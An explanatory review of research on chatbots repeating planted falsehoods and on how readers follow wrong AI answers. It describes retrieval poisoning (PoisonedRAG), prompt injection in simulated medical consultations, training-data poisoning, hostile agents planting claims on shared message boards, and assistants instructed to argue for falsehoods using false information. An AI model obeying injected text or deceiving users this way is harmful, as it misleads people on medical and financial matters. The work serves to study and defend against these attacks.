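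GPT-3.5 was the worst of the seven models, with an overall affirmation rate of 12.3 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best, at about 0.08 per cent. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1, according to Kelley in *Study*, a news release from the university. All seven models are now old, and the best had an affirmation rate near zero, so repetition alone is probably a weak way to manipulate a current chatbot. DeepSeek's results are hard to interpret because it often answered sarcastically when the researchers argued with it.

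Arguments may sway models more than repetition does. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tried to talk models out of correct answers over several turns, then asked the original question again without the persuasive text to check that the model had not merely gone along with the argument. GPT-4o-mini changed some correct answers and still gave the false ones at this check. Another group, writing in Stuff (2026), pressured chatbots in conversation about the content of films and novels. Claude resisted best, with Grok and ChatGPT fairly close behind and Gemini and DeepSeek further back. The researchers do not know why some systems resist better than others, or whether the ranking would hold for medical claims.

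Agents that read one another's messages can also repeat a planted claim without a persistent user. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes agents that had to schedule a meeting through shared message boards. Hostile agents kept claiming that one participant would be travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had accepted this claim, the researchers asked the agent again whether the person was travelling. Given the full conversation, the agents answered falsely 58 per cent of the time.

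The researchers then used another model to find the messages that supported the false claim. Removing them all cut false answers to 2 per cent. Removing only the most important message left the rate at 50 per cent, because the remaining copies were enough to sustain the error. Removing one fraudulent post from a message board may also do little if a model can find the others. The researchers had picked cases in which an agent had already fallen for a false claim, so the 58 per cent does not estimate how often agents do so.

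In most of these experiments, the falsehood seems to have had little lasting effect on the model. Four of the models in the Arizona study corrected all of their false affirmations when the researchers presented them again in new conversations. Starting a new chat is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not help if the user repeats the falsehood there. The repetition experiments also provide little evidence about whether models invent support for false claims, since they mainly recorded whether a model affirmed the claim.

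### Planted pages and documents

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. She called it bixonimania and blamed it on blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting by Nature, describes how in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched.

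The bixonimania preprints gave readers ample warning that they were fake. Osmanovic Thunström lists the clues in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The funders include the Sideshow Bob Foundation, and the methods section states that the paper is made up. The chatbots' published replies mention none of this, which makes bixonimania the best example of chatbots repeating a source's claims without its warnings. Copilot also called the disease "relatively rare", a detail it may have invented or taken from the planted texts.

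The bixonimania test was a demonstration, not a controlled experiment. A few striking replies do not show how often chatbots mentioned the disease, and some of the questions named it. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after ruling out everything else. People also missed the clues that the disease was fake. Other researchers cited the work in a peer-reviewed journal, which she thinks made the disease look more credible to the models. It is also unclear how the claim got into the answers. She wanted to show that it could get there through training data, but the replies appeared within months of the planting, so at least some of them more likely drew on web search.

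Attacks succeed more often in controlled experiments, where conditions favour the attacker. *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 paper by Wei Zou and colleagues, tested the effect of planting five false passages per question in a searchable collection of millions of texts. The system gave the false answer the researchers wanted about 90 per cent of the time. They had written the passages to match the questions closely so that the system would retrieve them. A manipulator on the open web cannot be sure which questions people will ask or which pages a search engine will choose.

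*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports a similar rate for commercial chatbots. Researchers simulated conversations between patients and three models and inserted text meant to produce unsafe recommendations. They succeeded in 102 of 108 trials, including every trial with two of the models and 30 of 36 with the third. Some of the inserted text was fake guidelines and meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies). The trials show that models will follow manipulative text, but they do not measure how much a model's own inventions add, because the attacker supplied the supporting evidence.

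Planted text may also do harm during training. NYU Langone describes work by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team, who deliberately contaminated the training data of medical models. Misinformation making up 0.001 per cent of the data, which can still be a lot of text, was enough to raise the risk of harmful answers.

### Do models repeat falsehoods only when good sources are missing?

A chatbot may repeat propaganda because someone has manipulated it, or because it found no better source. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish huge numbers of articles. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard took this as a sign that the network was succeeding in feeding propaganda to chatbots.

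Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They questioned four chatbots and found false claims in only 5 per cent of the answers and references to the network's sites in 8 per cent. The references mostly concerned narrow subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. They argued that such gaps in coverage, known as data voids, explain the references better than successful manipulation does. Their rate of false claims is not directly comparable with NewsGuard's, because some of NewsGuard's questions were leading or asked the chatbot to write up the false story.

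Other evidence supports the missing-source explanation. Kelley reports that all seven models in the Arizona study were more susceptible on obscure topics. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven common vaccine myths that many sources refute, sometimes wording the prompts as a convinced believer would. All three models consistently rejected the myths, although their answers to the believer prompts were harder to read. By contrast, no true sources contradicted bixonimania at first, since no doctor publishes a page to deny a disease that nobody has heard of.

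But a model can evidently follow a falsehood in text it has just read even when it has access to the truth, so a shortage of true information cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o answered 99 per cent of Fastowski and Kasneci's questions correctly before they showed it a false statement. Minerva-7B usually had the true answer available internally when it wrote the false one. The collection in *PoisonedRAG* contained accurate texts as well as the planted ones.

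To separate the explanations, researchers can give a model a good source and a bad one together. For each clinical question, *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* gives the model an excerpt from an authentic medical guideline and an altered version of it, and asks it to choose the more trustworthy one. If the model chooses the altered version, the reason cannot be that it lacked a good source. The task is somewhat artificial, because a chatbot answering a patient is not asked to compare two versions.

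Even if data voids explain most of the propaganda that models repeat, a manipulator can still choose a subject on which little accurate information exists. Facebook, for example, has no genuine support number that a model could find instead of a fraudulent one.

### What caution changes

The one-line reminder in the 2025 Mount Sinai study cut the models' errors "nearly in half", according to Klang. That is a large effect for one sentence, but halving the worst rate, 83 per cent, would still leave a model accepting more than 40 per cent of the invented details. A reminder might also make a model doubt real but rare diseases. To test this, researchers would need to include true details among the false ones, as the Minerva-7B study did.

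The models in the Lancet Digital Health study were told to look for errors but still accepted close to half of the false recommendations in hospital notes. Stating penalties for wrong answers made the models in Kalai and colleagues' study more cautious, but not cautious enough.

Training seems to have a larger effect, judging by how many fewer errors GPT-5-mini makes than o4-mini. The two models differ in other ways, so training to suspend judgment may not explain all the improvement.

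Suspending judgment may also work better against accidental errors than against planted ones. Kalai and colleagues' remedy, for example, withholds an answer only if the model's two attempts disagree. An invented birthday may well change between attempts, but a model that reads the same fraudulent page both times will probably repeat the same number, and the check will let it through. Kalai and colleagues did not test their remedy on planted falsehoods. Fastowski and Kasneci's results give some reason for concern, because a model whose uncertainty falls as a falsehood is repeated may fail to decline when a manipulator has been most active.

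## Experiments on readers: how often people follow wrong answers, and what wording adds

A planted falsehood that a model repeats does harm only if somebody believes it or acts on it. Several research groups have given people wrong answers from a chatbot and recorded what they then wrote, chose or believed. Most of these experiments compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't, or a chatbot that is right with one that is wrong. A few compare different wordings, and only those can show whether wording makes people more likely to believe a falsehood or act on it.

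### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

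*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles. Most participants could consult GPT-4o inside the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some attempts and the puzzle's tempting wrong answer on others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0 per cent when its answers were right and 31.5 per cent when they were wrong. So the chatbot added 25 points when it was right and took away 14 when it was wrong. (The paper's abstract gives the loss as 15.)

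Shaw and Nave report that people followed the wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 73.2 per cent of the time across all three. Both figures leave out the trials on which people never opened the chat, which were nearly half. The combined figure is lower partly because about half of the people in the third experiment earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it, and they followed the wrong answers only about 58 per cent of the time.

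Neither figure is the chance that a faulty chatbot misleads someone. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was wrong, people opened the chat on 52.8 per cent of trials and followed its answer on 79.8 per cent of those, or 42 per cent of all trials where it was wrong. Many would have made the same mistake without the chatbot, because it gave the wrong answer that people already find tempting. The 14.3-point drop in right answers is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot made no difference on trials where people left it closed, that drop amounts to 27 right answers lost for every 100 wrong replies that people read.

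A manipulator who tampers with a good assistant has more to gain than this suggests, because his victims would otherwise have received right answers. The relevant fall is then from 71.0 to 31.5 per cent, or about 40 points. This is the effect of planting a falsehood. The experiment cannot show how much confident wording amplified it, because the chatbot presented all its wrong answers confidently.

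Having the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, against 65 per cent for people without it. Chatbot users who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

### Hurry, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Hurried people who opened the chat followed wrong answers about as often as unhurried people who did (72.3 per cent against 74.6 per cent), but they were worse at finding the right answer when they rejected the chatbot's. In the combined data, hurried people who read a wrong answer replaced it with the right one 6.2 per cent of the time and with another wrong one 13.8 per cent.

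In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong chatbot answers they read, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without money or feedback. They still did worse with the chatbot when it was wrong than without it, solving 45.5 per cent of the puzzles compared with 64.2 per cent.

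The money and the feedback came together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Feedback may have mattered a good deal, because it quickly showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. Chatbot users seldom learn this in time; Rivlin, for example, learned it the next day from his card charges.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. These are correlations, so they do not show that lowering someone's trust would make them less likely to follow wrong answers.

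### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reader who doesn't know the answer to a question can suspend judgment. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people would have preferred to do so, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also use a chatbot that ran on Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun.

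The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model would almost always invent an answer. If a chatbot is usually right, people who consult it have less reason to say "I don't know", and a fall in such replies would be a sign that the chatbot is useful. Here the advice was nearly always wrong, so the fall could not come from people having learned the right answer.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people with it declined 6 per cent. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with wrong answers they had recorded in advance. This time people declined 44 per cent of the questions without the chatbot's answers and 3 per cent with them.

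In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it, although people with the chatbot gave far fewer right answers.

Study 3 dropped the question about confidence, in case it had encouraged guessing. Some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table's figures for wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

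| Study 3 | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, unpaid | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| Chatbot, unpaid | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No chatbot, paid | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| Chatbot, paid | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Among unpaid people, access to the chatbot raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. On balance, 30 of those points came from a drop in "I don't know" answers and 17 from a drop in right answers. So the chatbot led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have known or guessed the right answer.

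The advice affected people even when they had not asked for it. In Study 4, it appeared on the page automatically, as an AI Overview does, and unpaid participants declined to answer 1 per cent of questions, compared with 35 per cent without the advice.

### What payment changed, and a prediction that failed

Before Studies 2, 3 and 4, the researchers registered a prediction that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that the chatbot would weaken this effect because a fluent answer would be hard to resist even with money at stake. The prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 3, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without the chatbot and by 6 with it, and the difference between those increases was not statistically significant.

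This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people using a chatbot still respond to consequences. But they declined so few questions to begin with that a rise of 6 percentage points brought the rate to only 8 per cent. In Study 2, where the researchers explained the payment once instead of before every question, payment did not significantly change the rate.

Payment had a larger effect on how people used the chatbot. In Study 3 they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions with payment, compared with 5.3 without. With payment, their share of right answers rose from 11 to 16 per cent. Payment had no such effect on people without the chatbot in that study, so the improvement probably came from ignoring bad advice more often.

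Paid people with the chatbot got 16 per cent of the questions right and 76 per cent wrong, which lost them an average of 6 cents a question under the scoring rule. People without it lost about half a cent. Ten cents is a small stake, so the results cannot show how people would behave with $768 at risk.

### Seventy-seven people and their clicks

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how planted errors survive in longer pieces of work than answers to film questions. They recruited 77 people from two universities and recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting as they worked with GPT-4 on three kinds of task. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to include errors in each kind.

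One task was to rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. The model's output contained a wrong ranking and reasons for it, such as that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited there. Another task was to summarise a 700-word science article, and the model's summary contained 11 altered facts. The last was to plan a trip to Copenhagen, and the model's output contained 20 planted errors, such as wrong ticket prices and attractions that are not in the city. The researchers then compared people's behaviour with how much the errors had affected their finished work.

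People who kept more errors in their travel plans often pasted text five or six times in a minute, usually in whole paragraphs, and left it unedited. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. In the summary and travel tasks, people who kept fewer errors also tended to read the instructions carefully before using the model. Some wrote afterwards that they already had a rough idea of what they wanted to say.

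Nine people in the ranking task hesitated over the model's errors and typed a question to it, but then accepted the errors and relied on it heavily. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" A participant who had argued with the model reported that "it convinced me". Like Gaudreau, these people made the mistake of checking the model's answers with the model itself, although they had a search engine on the same screen. A model that argues for a falsehood may persuade people more than one that merely states it, but these nine cases can't establish that.

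The researchers told participants to use the model, gave them 15 minutes per task, and warned them that careless work might reduce their pay. People in a hurry may both paste more and miss more errors, so pasting may not have caused the missed errors. Every participant was also given output with planted errors, and no comparison group used a model that made only its usual mistakes, so the study is better evidence of how errors end up in finished work than of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

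### Would a sensible person have followed these answers?

Participants could have been delegating sensibly when they said "I don't know" less often, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they cannot have been, because the advice was usually wrong. Whether a decision is sensible depends on the evidence a person has, and the participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions on which the model would fail. Nobody told them afterwards which answers were wrong, either.

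Under the payment rule, a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, so people could expect to make money by answering whenever their chance of being right was above one half. Paid participants who had the chatbot in Study 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If they meant that as a probability, they were right to answer, given what they believed. Their overconfidence was understandable, because when the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest but often got the others right. Participants in the unpaid experiments had even less reason to decline, since a wrong answer cost them nothing.

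Shaw and Nave's participants also did better with their unreliable chatbot than without it. In the first experiment they scored 51 per cent on average across its right and wrong answers, against 46 per cent for people working alone. A right answer from the chatbot raised scores by 25.2 points and a wrong one lowered them by 14.3, so it helps on average if it is right more than 36 per cent of the time, assuming that people would treat a more or less accurate chatbot in the same way. Shaw and Nave accept the general point, and Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article based on their work, says that deferring to AI "may be entirely rational" where it is more accurate than human judgment.

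Still, some of the overreliance in the puzzles is hard to excuse, because anyone can check the tempting answer in a few seconds. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1 more, they cost $1.20 together, not $1.10. People who had money at stake and got feedback rejected wrong answers twice as often, which suggests that many of the others could have caught the mistake but did not check. Not checking is fairly sensible when nothing is at stake, but it becomes a problem if people do the same with telephone numbers and medicines.

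Even where deferring is sensible, a fraudster can exploit it, because he picks the question.

### Engineered errors and old models

These studies cannot measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary life, because the researchers set the error rates. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues' was wrong almost always. If a chatbot is wrong on one question in twenty, people who follow 80 per cent of its mistakes are misled on only 4 per cent of questions.

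The researchers also chose errors that people would find hard to spot. The wrong puzzle answers were tempting, and few people remember details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Readers would surely reject a higher share of random mistakes. But manipulators also choose plausible falsehoods, so the experiments are probably a better guide to how often people accept deliberate falsehoods than to how often they accept ordinary errors.

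GPT-4o is an old model by now, but its age matters less because Shaw and Nave dictated its answers. A newer model under the same instructions would give people much the same text to judge. People who have since used better chatbots might trust them more, as the theory predicts, or might have learned from being misled. In the film experiments, a newer model would reduce people's accuracy less, since it would answer more of the questions correctly.

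Even allowing for these objections, most people who consult a chatbot follow its plausible wrong answer when they have no easy way or no strong reason to check it. They also feel surer than they would have felt alone. Neither result depends on the chatbot being wrong often, although nobody has yet repeated the film experiments with advice that is usually right.

### When people are free to look things up

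Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether theirs used any. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let 199 people check a chatbot's answers against any source they liked and used a browser extension to record which pages they visited. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answer already on the page, and three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the wrong one was the *Anopheles* mosquito.

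People accepted wrong answers even when they could search the web. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots rather than on the answer itself. Some checked everything because they assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never checked. They were paid 10 pence for each question they answered, which gave them little reason to check.

The theory of checking assumed that readers weigh the chance of an error against the effort of checking. If checking is mostly a personal habit, a more accurate model will reduce it less than the theory predicts. A fraudster would still deceive the people who never check but not the habitual checkers, however accurate the model was. The experiment did not test this directly, because every participant's chatbot was equally accurate.

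People who consulted a second AI system gave more right answers, while people who searched the web did not. The benefit of a second system may not extend to planted falsehoods, because the researchers controlled only their own chatbot's errors, which another system was not especially likely to repeat. When the falsehood is on the web, two systems can retrieve it from the same place, as Google and ChatGPT did with the fraudulent cruise line number.

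### What readers infer from an explanation

The experiments described so far varied whether an answer was available and whether it was right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined how much readers can tell from the text of an answer. They defined a model's confidence as the probability it assigns internally to its chosen answer, and a reader's confidence as the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is right. Users normally don't see the model's internal probability. In the paper's made-up example, the model's confidence in an answer is 46 per cent, but a reader of its explanation thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the answer is right.

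The researchers measured two gaps between readers and models. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely their confidence matches how often the model is right. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A reader who is 90 per cent sure of every answer, right or wrong, cannot discriminate at all. The experiments involved 301 people and used exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

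When readers saw the models' usual explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right and were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the explanations did not convey all the information the models had about their own reliability. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to judge the answers themselves, so they had to rely on the explanations.

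The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the questions. The researchers chose questions that spanned the whole range of the models' confidence, so GPT-3.5 got 55 per cent right, PaLM 2 50 per cent and the GPT-4o version 63 per cent. Readers who expected a chatbot to be right about 80 per cent of the time would have overestimated all three. With a current model and everyday questions, the same expectation might be too low. The discrimination gap depends less on the choice of questions, because a reader who is too trusting or too suspicious overall can still tell good answers from bad.

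### The same answer in different words

The second part of the same research is a better test of amplification. Steyvers and colleagues kept the model's answer fixed and had it write nine explanations, one for each combination of three levels of certainty and three lengths. The explanations opened with "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", according to UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked.

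Readers gave the lowest estimates when the model said it was not sure, significantly higher ones when it said it was somewhat sure, and the highest when it said it was sure. Since the answer was the same, the difference must come from the explanation. This is the best evidence here that wording alone can make a false answer more believable. Matching the words to the model's own confidence narrowed both gaps, so hedging may be a remedy.

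Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A longer explanation contains more claims, so this result gives some support to the idea that invented detail makes a falsehood more convincing. Meta AI's reply to Gaudreau, for example, was longer than a plain yes because it added that Meta lists the number. But a long explanation may contain good reasons, and the experiment did not test whether fabricated reasons impress readers more.

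These experiments measured readers' estimates of the chance that the model was right. A reader might put that chance at 90 per cent instead of 70 and still do the same thing. Wording changes readers' behaviour only when it moves their estimate past the point at which they would stop checking.

### Strong, weak and plain wording in four languages

Rathi and colleagues came closer to measuring a decision. They recruited bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair, and gave them difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Malawi is. Participants saw only the opening words of the model's reply, such as "It is most likely", so they had to choose from the wording alone whether to use the answer or look it up later.

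People were more willing to rely on strong openings such as "I'm confident it is" than on weaker ones. The table shows how often they relied on the strong ones and how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording in a separate test on exam questions. Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate the risk that a reader relies on a strongly worded wrong answer.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
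|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The risk estimate is rough because it combines reliance measured on geography questions with error rates on exam questions. It also assumes that people would rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, although real readers see the answer and can sometimes tell that it is wrong.

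The Japanese results suggest that hedges don't protect readers equally well in every language. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but participants took its Japanese hedges less seriously than the English equivalents. If people often use "I think" to be polite, the phrase carries little information about doubt.

Rathi and colleagues also briefly report that people tend to rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is", even more than on strongly worded ones. This result matters more for manipulation than the differences between languages. Perhaps "I'm confident" reminds readers that the answer could be wrong. Models also rarely express their degree of confidence unless the user asks, so readers usually get plain wording.

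This evidence suggests that adding a phrase such as "I am sure" to a planted falsehood does not make readers follow it more often than plain wording does, although the theory predicted that assured wording would. A hedge makes people less willing to rely on an answer, but they seem to rely on a plain answer as much as on an assured one.

### Warm and chatty replies

The manner of a reply can also lead people to trust it. Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant asked it one question from a prepared list and received false information. One of the false claims was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer, according to the Penn State news article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

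Participants given a highly conversational assistant found the false information more credible than did those given a less conversational one. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and lack human judgment. A conversational reply makes people less likely to apply this rule, which removes one reason for caution.

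Every participant received false information, so the experiment cannot show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling truth from falsehood or more trusting of everything. Either effect would help a manipulator. Amplification requires only that the style make the falsehood more effective, and participants did find it more credible in that style. This does not show whether anyone would have acted on the advice about ginger.

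The researchers also varied how participants could check the information. Some saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong, some had to click a verification button to continue, some could choose whether to click one, and some had neither icon nor button. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked.

People who choose to click may be more suspicious to begin with, so comparing them with people who don't click can exaggerate the effect of checking. The compulsory button avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to use it. But it also makes the result less relevant to ordinary chatbots, whose users can carry on without checking.

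Yazan and colleagues found something similar when they compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. People agreed with the warm one more often when it was wrong, which the researchers tentatively attributed to greater uncertainty. Warmth affected people who were left to decide whether to believe the answer, but it did not determine whether people checked. Both experiments concern friendliness rather than certainty, and a chatbot can be friendly while saying it is unsure.

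### An answer at all, or a confident one?

Simply having an answer accounts for much of what these experiments found. In the film experiments, having an answer almost eliminated "I don't know" responses and raised confidence by 46 points. The researchers had told the model to answer briefly, so long, impressive explanations can hardly have caused this. But the answers were unhedged, and no group received the same answers with a warning of doubt, so some of the effect may come from the lack of hedging.

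Measuring both how often people follow a wrong answer and how much the wording adds would require one experiment with four groups: no answer, a plain wrong answer, the same answer with "I am sure" and the same answer with "I am not sure". None of these studies did that. Steyvers and colleagues measured belief, Rathi and colleagues measured a choice about an answer that people could not see, and Marcoccia and colleagues measured what people wrote. Their percentages are on different scales, so they can't be meaningfully subtracted from one another.

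The experiments show the direction of wording's effect more clearly than its size. An unhedged falsehood is more believable than a hedged one, and a plain statement is at least as effective as an emphatic one. A model that repeats a planted falsehood confidently therefore makes it more believable than a model that admits its doubts would. But if a fraudster has already stated flatly on a message board that this is the cruise line's number, the model's confident wording probably adds little, unless the reader trusts the model more than the message board.

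None of these experiments compared answers from different sources. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it, and find the deference to the chatbot striking by contrast. But much of the earlier work on advice studied people who already had an opinion to defend. Someone who has no idea what colour a cartoon turtle is might copy a stranger's answer as readily as a chatbot's.

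In one earlier study that Yazan and colleagues review, Spatharioti and others had people research consumer products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those with the AI tool tended to accept the first answer they got, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low. In another, by Anderl and others, people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text like Wikipedia's, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in it. Both studies suggest that people are more likely to accept a false claim when a chatbot presents it. But a search engine also shows other results next to the false one, so some of the difference may come from the lack of alternatives in a single answer rather than from the chatbot's wording.

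## Experiments with assistants set to mislead

The chatbots in the experiments on readers mostly just gave a wrong answer. An assistant controlled by a manipulator could also argue for the falsehood, answer objections and exploit what it knows about the user. Several research groups have set models to mislead people and measured how often people went along with them.

### Five conversations with an adviser

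In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments on whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps misleading them. They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general knowledge. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got 47 per cent of them right, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

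Participants answered all 30 questions and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the instructions, the researchers called the assistant "an advisor" and warned that it might not always be correct. They did not disclose that they had told GPT-4.5, the model behind it, to argue for a particular answer and had allowed it to use false information.

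In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one did each half the time. In the fifth, every assistant, including the "helpful" one, argued against the participant's own answer.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 were told the right answer after each conversation, and the 128 in Experiment 2 were not. The fifth question in both was one the student had been unsure about, and the assistant's answer to it was right about half the time. Experiment 3 randomly assigned whether each of its 420 students got this feedback. Its fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always had to talk the student out of a right answer. The table shows how often the assistant succeeded in the fifth conversation.

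| Fifth conversation | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, feedback (Experiment 1) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure, no feedback (Experiment 2) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and right, feedback (Experiment 3) | 67% | – | 21% |
| Student sure and right, no feedback (Experiment 3) | 38% | – | 48% |

The assistant's record made a large difference to its influence when people received feedback about its mistakes. Without feedback, the researchers detected no difference, even when the assistant had been wrong four times in a row, because the gap between 38 and 48 per cent is small enough to be chance.

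### The helpful assistant's first lie

When the assistant argued for a falsehood, 67 per cent of the students who had received feedback gave up a right answer that they had typically been about 95 per cent sure of. Among students who had received no feedback, the same kind of assistant succeeded only 38 per cent of the time. So feedback protected people from an assistant that had always misled them, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one that had been honest until then.

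This fits the theory's prediction that an accurate model gives a manipulator more trust to exploit.

People seem to lose more trust in an assistant after a bad record than they gain after a good one. In Experiment 4, which used GPT-5, people who disagreed with the assistant in the first conversation switched to its answer 83 per cent of the time. After four helpful conversations the figure was 90 per cent, which was not a significant rise. A later comparison that adjusted for the mix of true and false claims found a rise from 74 to 90 per cent, which was just significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust such assistants from the start and lose trust only when they see the mistakes.

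People's behaviour changed less than their opinions. Students in Experiment 1 rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent adopted its answer in the fifth conversation. The researchers estimate that about 40 per cent of people that unsure would have switched by chance. The students also couldn't tell why the assistant had been wrong, rating honest error (5.7 out of 7) about as likely as deliberate deception (5.9). A reader who notices a planted falsehood may therefore mistake it for a hallucination.

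### Bare hints and human advisers

Half of the students in Experiment 3 saw a one-line message from "The LLM Assistant" that gave its answer without a reason, instead of having a conversation. In the fifth round, these hints persuaded 17 per cent of students to abandon a right answer, while conversations persuaded 42 per cent. With feedback, hints from an assistant with a helpful record succeeded 25 per cent of the time, and hints from one with an unhelpful record succeeded 6 per cent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent.

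Both groups saw the same kind of falsehoods, so the 25-point difference must come from how the assistant presented them. This is good evidence of amplification, but it does not show which part of the presentation caused it. A conversation is longer than a hint and includes reasons and replies to objections. The instructions also described the hints as coming from an "experimental" AI assistant, which may have made some students less willing to rely on them.

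Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Of the 386 American adults who took part online, 263 made the decisions and the others acted as advisers. All the decision-makers got feedback. They ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83 per cent of conversations and with human advisers in 65 per cent. Both figures include conversations in which the adviser had agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded them 83 per cent of the time and humans 50 per cent.

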